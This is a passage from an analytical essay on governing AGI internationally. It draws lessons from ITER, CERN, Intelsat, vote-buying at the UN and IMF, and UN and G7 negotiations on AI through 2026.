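Progress has since improved. ITER (2025) reported that in 2024 and 2025 the project was somewhat ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than planned. Europe completed its last section of the vacuum vessel in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). In November, workers lowered the seventh of nine modules into place, and the project was about six months ahead of schedule. The last two modules should follow by the middle of 2027.

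ITER still has the same seven members and still relies on parts contributed in kind, so neither arrangement makes it impossible to keep to a schedule. But a new schedule is easier to keep to than an old one, and the members have now made most of the parts they used to argue about. Workers still have to weld the modules into one sealed chamber and get the reactor running. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that the project has kept Russia as a member despite EU sanctions.

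### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN has more members than ITER but spends most of its money itself. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote in the CERN Council and pays mainly in cash, in proportion to its national income. A simple majority decides most questions. Budgets and the choice of a director-general need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member needs unanimity.

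The larger members still had more influence than their single votes gave them. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the LHC, but Germany and the United Kingdom held out until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay more. CERN could hardly have built the machine against the wishes of two of its largest funders. The Council approved it that December, but to save money it planned to build the machine in two stages, leaving out a third of the main magnets until 2008. Contributions from Japan, the United States and other non-members later allowed the Council to agree in 1996 to build the whole machine by 2005, though it also cut CERN's budget under pressure from Germany.

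CERN's engineers kept control of the design. Firms in France, Germany and Italy assembled the 1,232 largest magnets to the same design, using superconducting cable and other main components that CERN supplied. If one firm had fallen badly behind, CERN could have moved some of its work to another.

The LHC was still late and over budget. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the planned 2.6 billion, and CERN postponed completion to 2007. The first beams circulated in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets, and the machine didn't run again until November 2009. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

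CERN also accepted some contributions as parts instead of money, with mixed results. In 2007 a magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test because of a design error. But the LHC's particle detectors, which research institutes from dozens of countries built largely from parts they supplied themselves, worked well. The institutes wanted to use the detectors for their own research, so they had a strong reason to make the parts fit. ITER's members also wanted their industries to gain experience, which a company can do even if its part arrives late.

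### Intelsat's American majority

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country chose an international one to gain a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. Its largest telephone company, AT&T, planned its own network but had little commercial reason to serve those countries. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to organise the system with other governments. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements.

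Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. New members could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own, which meant at least some from Europe.

For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months but could not stop it if those three countries sided with the United States.

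Most decisions at Intelsat were unanimous, as they were in ITER's Council. But a European government that objected at Intelsat knew it might soon be outvoted, which put pressure on it to compromise. Kemp wants the same pressure in the climate talks.

COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Firms from member countries could expect contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. So unlike Japan at ITER, a government that wanted work for its industry could not force the project to accept a worse part.

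Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, only eight months after the founding agreements, because COMSAT had ordered it before governments signed them. Another satellite missed its intended orbit in 1966, and a launch failed in 1968, but Intelsat still covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had more than 60 members by then and more than 140 when it became a private company in 2001. The growth in membership did not noticeably slow the early launches, but most new members had few votes and joined a network that others had already designed.

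Supporters of a coalition can fairly cite the founding of Intelsat. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the founding talks because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, which further reduced the number of parties.

The founders also postponed their hardest disputes by promising to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Those talks began in February 1969 with delegations from all the members. Reaching agreement took three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and the new terms took effect four years after the talks began. They capped the United States' share of the vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition lasting until 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional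 networks. Every country got one vote in a new assembly, but other bodies still weighted votes. The satellites kept working during the talks because the interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them.

### Members, technology and procurement

ITER has the fewest members of the three projects but has been by far the slowest, so more members don't always mean more delay. Three projects are too few to prove that the number of members doesn't matter, especially since their engineers faced very different tasks. American engineers had already put a communications satellite into the high orbit that Intelsat used. CERN had decades of experience with particle accelerators and could put the LHC in an existing tunnel. No tokamak had produced more energy than its operators put in, and ITER is nearly ten times the size of the largest earlier one.

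Projects run by a single government have run into the same trouble. In the United States, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tried to build a fusion device, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment. Its twisted steel parts had to fit so precisely that the laboratory could not build it as promised, and the project was years late and tens of millions of dollars over budget when it ended in 2008. Another American laboratory finished a fusion machine in 1986 but lost the money to run it before anyone had switched it on.

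The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas is the closest comparison to the LHC. It would have been a larger accelerator for similar physics, but the United States controlled the project. Its estimated cost more than doubled, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Congress also ended American participation in ITER in 1999, but the other members redesigned the reactor to cost about half the original estimate, and the United States later rejoined.

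The physicist Steven Weinberg told Khatchadourian that international collaborations are hard to turn off. That helps a good project survive an unfriendly legislature, but it also keeps a bad one going. An AGI project could be dangerous if no member can stop the work after a safety failure.

The national projects suggest that ITER would have been late even if one country had built it. Dividing the manufacturing among the members made its technical problems harder to solve, as the dispute over the Japanese cable shows. Nobody can say how much of the delay came from each cause, because there is no similar project with a common budget to compare it with. The number of members mattered mainly because each one wanted a share of the work. CERN had more members but avoided much of this problem by collecting cash from them and choosing most of the suppliers itself.

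### How far AI development resembles these projects

ITER's members could tolerate a delay of several years because no rival was about to finish a similar reactor. If an AGI project started four years late, someone else might already have built AGI. Intelsat is a better guide to how quickly an international project can start, but it still took two years of talks to create, and it began with a company that had money and a satellite on order. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom points out that no international organisation runs a leading AGI project and, as far as the public knows, neither does any national government. An international project would have to hire experts from private firms or take over work those firms had begun.

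AI hardware should be easier to share than a fusion reactor. Companies mass-produce chips to standard designs, so members could contribute computing power in kind without the risk that one country's chips wouldn't fit another's machine. Members might still demand that the project hire their researchers or train models in their own data centres. Spreading the work over more sites would make it harder to coordinate and give spies more places to attack.

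Secrecy is a larger difference between these projects and AI. Governments declassified much of their fusion research in 1958, when progress had stalled, and shared it even across the Cold War divide. CERN publishes its results. Leading AI developers, however, keep their best models secret for commercial and security reasons. Intelsat faced some of this problem because American export rules made it hard to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Forethought suggests giving a few founding members full access to AGI technology and a larger group limited access. Members with limited access would have to make decisions about systems they could not fully inspect.

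Satellites had military uses, but armed forces built their own networks and left Intelsat to run a civilian one. That separation would be harder with AGI, because a model that does ordinary office work could also analyse intelligence or plan a cyberattack. Governments would therefore be more reluctant to share control of AGI than they were to share control of telephone satellites.

For Intelsat to reach the world, the United States needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, on which every country had a vote. An AGI developer can sell its services worldwide from data centres at home, but it currently depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Those suppliers could demand better terms than Europe got from the Intelsat negotiations in 1964, though the bargaining might then take longer.

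Intelsat's promise to renegotiate worked partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States accepted less control later in return for a quick start and control over early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. The leader in AGI might instead pull further ahead by using its systems to build better ones. It would then have less reason to give up control in a renegotiation, and the other members would have less power to force it to.

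## Who captures international organisations, and are small groups safer?

Intelsat's founding agreement openly gave the United States a majority. Governments can also gain control that no treaty gives them. A rich government can pay other members for their votes. The strongest member can settle a decision before anyone votes, because the others don't want it to leave. A bloc of like-minded governments can use an organisation's own rules against its purpose. These methods also work on small groups, sometimes with less money or effort, although critics of inclusive governance fear them in a body of 193 states, many of them poor or authoritarian.

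### Paying for votes

Elected members of the Security Council serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. If other governments pay for votes, a country's aid should rise when it joins and fall when it leaves. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested this using American aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001. They compared each country with itself in other years and allowed for worldwide changes in aid. A seat raised a country's American aid by 59%, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

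The aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell almost to its old level after the country left. Donors would probably have kept paying if they had simply noticed the country's needs. The amount also depended on how much the Council mattered that year, which Kuziemko and Werker judged by counting *New York Times* articles about it. Members got essentially nothing extra in quiet years, but their American aid rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million, in the busiest ones. Countries start campaigning for seats years ahead, so they can't arrange to serve during a crisis.

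The pattern is more reliable than the percentages. Kuziemko and Werker counted a country with no American aid as receiving $1, so going from no aid to a little appears as an enormous percentage increase. When they left out the years without aid, the increase in busy years fell to about 40%. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8% on average, which could easily be chance, but by 53% in the busiest years. The clearest increase came from UNICEF, the children's agency, which Americans had always led.

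Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether members voted as the United States wanted. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) did, using votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. It compared elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year with those that disagreed at least once. Members that always agreed received 42% more American aid, and 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once got no significant increase. Across all elected members, however they voted, American aid rose by about 18%, which was only weakly significant. The money therefore seems to depend on how a member votes as well as on its seat, though for World Bank loans the difference between the two groups was too small to be sure of.

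Neither study proves that aid changed a vote. Dreher and colleagues controlled for how often each country sided with the United States in the General Assembly, and their result held. But a new government might become friendlier to Washington for its own reasons, then vote with the United States and receive more aid. Peter Burleigh, the acting American ambassador to the UN in 1998 and 1999, said he was not aware of the United States actively shaping aid around upcoming votes, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum.

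If the United States does pay, it seems to use different channels for different countries. Dreher and colleagues found that allies got direct American aid, while less friendly governments got loans from the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. When Ecuador joined the Council in 1991, for example, its president often opposed the United States. American aid to Ecuador fell during its term, but its World Bank loans rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990 and were $173 million in 1991. Ecuador voted for the American position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two others.

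These payments may not help the people whose government receives them. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, reports that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% relative to those of other countries, and that the members became less democratic. Misum (2022), a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, found that while a country sat on the Council, the World Bank put more projects in regions that shared its leader's ethnicity. The bias came mainly from the Bank's ordinary lending arm and was weaker in the arm that gives grants and interest-free loans, which follows stricter rules. An AI body that shared out money or computing power by a fixed formula might likewise give its leading members less to bargain with.

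Governments may also pay to get onto a council. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that give more aid are more likely to win a seat. Burleigh said that candidates often raise their aid "as a kind of sweetener".

### Small states and the whaling votes

The International Whaling Commission gives every member one vote, including small countries with no whaling industry. Environmentalists have long accused Japan of using aid to buy support there. They counted nine such countries voting with Japan in 2000 and nearly 20 a few years later, ENN's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* reports. In 2000 Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned and accused Japan of "international extortion" over a vote on a whale sanctuary, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the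 future of the world's whales*.

Japan and the countries it allegedly paid denied any bargain. But a Japanese fisheries official, Maseyuku Komatsu, told Australian television that since Japan had no military power, "our means is diplomatic communication and Overseas Development Assistance", Inter Press Service reported. Still, the environmentalists' count comes from one side in the dispute, and small island states may have their own reasons to oppose limits on fishing and hunting at sea.

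Lifting the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling required three quarters of the votes. Japan never got them, and it left the commission in 2019. Creating a whale sanctuary also required three quarters, so Japan's side could block one with little more than a quarter. The high threshold protected the ban from a rich country buying votes, but it also made new protections for whales easy to block.

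Open membership made the commission easier to capture, because a government that wanted more votes could encourage friendly countries to join. Nobody could do this in a body that already included every country, but a coalition that planned to admit others later would have to watch for it.

### How the United States controls the IMF

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, usually in return for promises to cut deficits, reform banks or change other policies. A simple majority can approve a loan, and the United States has only about 17% of the votes. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), the political scientist Randall Stone explains how it often gets its way anyway. He calls this informal governance. Alongside the written rules, members tolerate unwritten ones that let a powerful country take control when it cares enough about a decision.

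IMF staff negotiate each loan with the borrower, and the managing director then brings it to a board of representatives from member countries. The board cannot amend the loan and almost always approves it unanimously, so whoever influences the proposal largely decides the outcome. Most board members never see the negotiators' confidential instructions or progress reports, but the United States has other ways to follow the negotiations. The IMF has its headquarters in Washington, and the American board member routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. Senior US Treasury officials were also closely involved in the negotiations during the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Confidentiality helps the staff resist pressure from most governments, but it also increases the influence of the United States, which is the best informed.

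Stone tested this on IMF programmes in 96 countries from 1992 to 2002, counting how many of 19 kinds of condition applied to each. He took American aid as a sign that a country mattered to Washington. The IMF was 39% more likely to offer a programme to a country that received American aid. Among well-run countries in urgent need of money, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) was associated with a third fewer kinds of condition. Urgent need made no difference for countries without American aid. This makes it harder to argue that aid recipients just had better policies, because better policies should also have helped them when they didn't urgently need money.

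In ordinary cases, IMF staff set the terms themselves. Stone argues that other members put up with occasional American control because they mostly agree with the United States about economic policy, and because it might otherwise act outside the IMF. He expects states to delegate less where their interests conflict for a long time, as in trade. Countries with leading AI developers may have such a lasting conflict with countries that have none. If so, the countries without leading developers have good reason to refuse an AI agency's staff the freedom that IMF staff have.

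Companies can also use this route. In Stone's 2008 model, private firms had little reason to lobby over IMF programmes because the IMF's usual policies already suited them. But Park and Stone's *Lobbying for Conditionality* later found that IMF programmes contained more conditions on finance and labour markets when American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking, and fewer when those firms lobbied more broadly. An AI company could influence an international body through its own government, much as fossil-fuel lobbyists worked through Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in the climate talks.

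### Authoritarian governments as a bloc

Authoritarian governments have reasons to keep international organisations weak, since a strong one might investigate their prisons or support their opponents. Researchers therefore expected organisations with more democratic members to give more power to international staff and courts, vote by majority more often and admit more outside groups, but most studies found little sign of this. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, suggest that earlier researchers missed a difference between two kinds of organisation.

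General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union or the African Union, can take up almost any problem their members share, while task-specific ones, such as the World Health Organization, have a defined job. Tallberg and Vikberg followed 17 general-purpose and 23 task-specific organisations between 1950 and 2019, measuring how democratic their members were on a scale from 0 to 1. In general-purpose organisations, a rise of 0.1 in the members' average was associated with more majority voting and more access for outside groups. The increase in majority voting was about as large as a switch from unanimity to a large majority for drafting and adopting the budget. The increase in power for staff and courts was not statistically significant, nor were any of these changes in task-specific organisations.

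Their explanation is that an authoritarian government can accept majority votes on a defined task but fears them in a body that might later turn to human rights. For example, Hungary resisted majority voting on EU foreign policy, which would have ended Viktor Orbán's power to block sanctions on Russia. If they are right, the mix of governments matters less for an agency that only tests AI models than for a project to build AGI. Such a project could affect nearly every part of its members' economies and politics, so its mandate would be unusually open-ended even if the treaty described a single task.

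Other research is mixed. Bae and Moon (2025) argue in *Regime-type composition of an intergovernmental organization and dispute settlement mechanisms* that organisations made up mostly of authoritarian states have little incentive to create or keep strong ways of settling disputes. But Kristina Daugirdas and Tom Ginsburg, whose study of about 400 founding treaties Tallberg and Vikberg summarise, found that authoritarian organisations protected their staff's independence and used majority voting about as much as others did.

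All of these studies compare rules, but a bloc can capture an organisation without changing its rules. The UN's Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which has 19 member governments, recommends which private groups may take part in UN meetings. Any member can delay an application by asking more questions. The Committee to Protect Journalists, which campaigns for press freedom, applied in 2012 and spent years answering questions. In May 2016 the UN committee voted ten to six to reject the application. Most of the ten, including China, Russia and Cuba, had authoritarian governments. Two months later the committee's 54-member parent body, the Economic and Social Council, overruled the decision by 40 votes to 5.

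The bloc had a majority in the small committee but fell far short of one in the larger council. Either a coalition that excluded authoritarian governments or a rule that sent such decisions straight to the council would have avoided the problem. When democracies leave an organisation, it becomes easier for such a bloc to win votes there. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, by Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, observes that several democracies have recently wavered in their support for international organisations while authoritarian states have increased their commitments.

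### What a majority would cost

Suppose a government wants to buy a decision on AI testing, every member has one vote, and each vote costs $45 million. That figure is Kuziemko and Werker's estimate of the extra American aid a country receives for a year on the Council when it is busiest. It is only a rough guide to the price of a vote, because they did not measure how much influence the aid bought, and the figure covers a whole year and is in 1996 dollars. The table shows the cost of passing or blocking a proposal if no member already agrees with the buyer.

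| Voting rule | Pass, 9 members | Block, 9 members | Pass, 193 members | Block, 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 votes, $225 million | 5 votes, $225 million | 97 votes, $4.4 billion | 97 votes, $4.4 billion |
| Two thirds | 6 votes, $270 million | 4 votes, $180 million | 129 votes, $5.8 billion | 65 votes, $2.9 billion |
| Unanimity | 9 votes, $405 million | 1 vote, $45 million | 193 votes, $8.7 billion | 1 vote, $45 million |

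If every vote costs the same, buying a majority costs much more in the larger body. But a rich democracy is unlikely to change its AI policy for $45 million. Under a two-thirds rule, the nine-member group costs more to control once each of its votes costs more than about $970 million. Whether a large body is safer therefore depends on who its members are as well as how many it has.

A buyer also rarely starts with no support. If 120 of the 193 governments already favoured the proposal, it would need only nine more votes, which would cost $405 million instead of $5.8 billion. The buyer could seek those votes from the poorest governments or those that cared least about AI. If it had leading AI developers, it might offer access to their models instead of aid.

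When decisions must be unanimous, a single vote can block them in a body of any size, and a buyer is more likely to find a cheap vote among 193 governments than among nine rich ones. This is the strongest argument for a small group, but it doesn't hold if the larger body votes by majority.

A body of all countries can also lose its protection against capture by delegating decisions to a smaller group. On the Security Council, the United States, France and the United Kingdom need six more votes to pass a resolution, provided no other permanent member vetoes it. Buying the votes of six elected members at $45 million each would cost $270 million, the same as buying a two-thirds majority in the nine-member coalition. Influencing an AI body with 193 members and a small executive board would cost about as much as influencing the board alone, unless the full membership could overrule the board.

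### One dominant member in a small group

A government whose participation the others need may not have to buy their support. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* describes this in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The United States had substantial control over the agenda, and the others usually deferred to its proposals. It could also threaten to move a discussion to a different group. When the larger G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, took over much of the G7's role, Stone predicted that it would be harder to influence because its main members had more varied interests.

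A coalition of democracies to govern AI would look more like the G7. If most AI developers were in the United States, it could threaten to leave or withhold its models, and eight allies might give way without a vote. Forethought expects the governments in such a coalition to check each other, but they could do so only if some of them controlled something the United States needed, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines.

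Adding many weak members would not stop a powerful country from controlling an international body. Nearly every country belongs to the IMF, yet the United States can still take control of the decisions it cares about most. Stone finds that where no single member dominates, as in the European Union, a few major members share informal control. Adding China to an AI body would probably limit American control more than adding a hundred countries without AI developers, but it would also bring in a powerful authoritarian government with aims of its own.

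A coalition that keeps authoritarian governments out at the start can still become less democratic later. In Tallberg and Vikberg's data, changes inside member countries caused 69% of the changes in how democratic an organisation's membership was, and countries joining or leaving caused the other 31%. Even in established democracies, some voters tell pollsters they would like a strong leader. If one of nine members turned authoritarian, it would hold a ninth of the votes, or a veto if decisions had to be unanimous. The others would need a rule for suspending it that it could not block.

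## What happened when all states negotiated about AI?

The UN's members have been negotiating about AI since 2024. On 22 September that year they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology, as part of a longer declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they promised an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and left the details for later. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, point out that the Compact contains no enforceable commitments on human rights or environmental protection.

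Just before the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, Russia proposed an amendment opposing UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, asked the Assembly not to consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Members then adopted the Pact without a vote. The Assembly can decide by majority when members disagree, whereas in the climate talks seven determined objectors might have blocked the Pact.

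### How the text changed

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy, compared the drafts as they appeared. Its *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the text of 19 March 2025, and its *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists what negotiators had removed by 4 June.

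| | Drafts of March and May 2025 | Draft of June 2025 | Resolution of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full Dialogue | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Who chooses the panel's 40 members | An independent committee (May draft) | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints it | Same as June |
| Panel's updates to the Assembly | Twice a year, to a new plenary on AI (May draft) | Once a year | Up to twice a year |
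| Staff | Support from three named UN bodies | Whatever the Secretary-General can arrange within existing resources | Same as June |
| Limit on the panel's report | None stated | "Non-prescriptive" | "Non-prescriptive" |

In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital called the June draft a "clear regression", mainly because it gave outside groups a smaller role. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, refused to support the same draft because it wanted more help for developing countries and wanted governments to stay in charge, which left little room for outside groups. Negotiators could not have fully satisfied both critics.

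Some later changes made the text stronger. The UN General Assembly's June draft only encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final resolution requires them to. It also gives the co-chairs of the second Dialogue the task of seeking "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. But by July the draft explicitly excluded military AI from the work of the panel and the Dialogue, and this remained in the final version.

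The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) as resolution 79/325, without a vote, on 26 August 2025. The resolution does not oblige any government or company to test a model, report an accident or limit what it builds. Its duties fall on UN officials and the panel's experts. The panel must write one summary report a year. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The resolution schedules meetings only for 2026 and 2027, and after that the Assembly can decide whether to continue.

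### What the United States and China wanted

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without demanding a vote, although on the same day it demanded a vote on a different text and cast the only vote against that text. Its position hardened in September, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

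In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members, and this time the United States insisted on a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

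China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less money and expertise, as a "core issue", and wanted its work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China could support the panel without giving up much, because the panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories or examine what the Chinese army does with AI.

China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that some AI policy experts in a private discussion thought the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments. No Western countries and few African countries had signed.

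### The first Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI.

The panel presented its first report there. The panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

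Governments disagreed about what the Dialogue was for. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on international human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights at all. Neither did Japan or Turkey, so the split was not simply between democracies and authoritarian governments. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February, which suggests that a bloc's joint statement can leave out things its members want.

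The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists areas of agreement, such as protecting children from harm by AI, but commits no government to anything. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that every country will accept.

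Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes that the process cannot constrain the United States or China. It suggests that other countries could do more modest work together, such as agreeing on common terms, risk categories and ways to report incidents. Costa Rica wants a minimum version of this by 2027. Shared reporting would help governments learn from each other's accidents, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

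### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed these weapons since 2014. Unlike participants in the Dialogue, they can add binding protocols to the convention, but they decide by consensus.

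In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what to do next. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. It failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *Guardian*. The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026) calls the result only a "minimal consensus" in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

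Bot Mutiny attributes the collapse to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Either way, a few military powers got their way against a large majority, which makes this a clear case in AI diplomacy of consensus producing a weak result.

It is harder to say what a vote would have achieved. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, but the Assembly can't make states give them up. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1996 and 1997 and finished in about a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three might still discourage others from using the weapons, but it would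 not cover some of the countries best able to build them.

### Did smaller groups do better?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the text for about two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and adopted it in May 2024. China did not take part, and neither did Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022.

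The binding treaty, written by a group made up mostly of democracies, requires governments to make sure that public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, including frontier developers, each government may either apply the treaty's rules or take other measures of its own. The treaty excludes defence, and governments need not apply it to national security. The United States, which was among the countries that resisted a general duty on companies, signed in September 2024, as did the United Kingdom and the EU, but the treaty binds a country only once it ratifies.

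The G7 moved faster. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The G7 later added a framework for companies to report how they follow the code, and updated the framework in May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues note that the declarations leaders adopted at their summit in Évian the next month did not mention the process. Child safety got more attention, and the leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

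The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, show how the topic affects who signs. At Bletchley, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 others signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. At New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both signed again. None of these declarations created legal duties. The summits' most practical result was probably a network of government institutes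 that several countries set up after Bletchley to test AI models.

The EU's AI Act is the main exception to these voluntary texts. It is binding law in 27 countries and covers foreign companies that sell there. The EU could pass it because its members had already accepted majority voting and a common court. Even so, the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force in 2024, and in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems by 16 months.

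The United States has also formed its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By mid-2026, 24 members had signed its declaration, which is not binding either. Several experts in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues questioned what the group offered.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks, a roughly tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, when Costa Rica and Spain circulated their first draft. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, though on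 a newer and harder set of tasks.

The table shows how much longer AI's tasks would become during a negotiation of each length if this rate held. AI improved more slowly in some of those years, so the last column does not describe actual progress.

| Process | Governments | Time taken | Result | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact to first Dialogue | 193 | 21 months | Expert report, meeting and summary | About 60 times |
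| Council of Europe convention | 57, plus the EU | 25 months | Binding treaty with large exemptions | About 120 times |
| G7 code of conduct | 7, plus the EU | 5 months | Voluntary code | About 3 times |

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in how METR timed people on the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the estimates for individual models could be off by a factor of more than two. The UN panel gives a slower rate, a doubling every four to seven months. Even at seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold between the Compact and the first Dialogue.

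At METR's rate, models will handle tasks nearly seven times as long at the second Dialogue as at the first, and ten times as long when each of the panel's reports is replaced as when it was published. Longer tasks do not make AI more dangerous in the same proportion. A human rights treaty may not need to change whenever models improve, but a testing standard probably would. According to ICC (2025), a response by the International Chamber of Commerce, the March 2025 draft included a call for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field." The final resolution dropped this wording, though it lets the panel publish shorter briefs between its annual reports.

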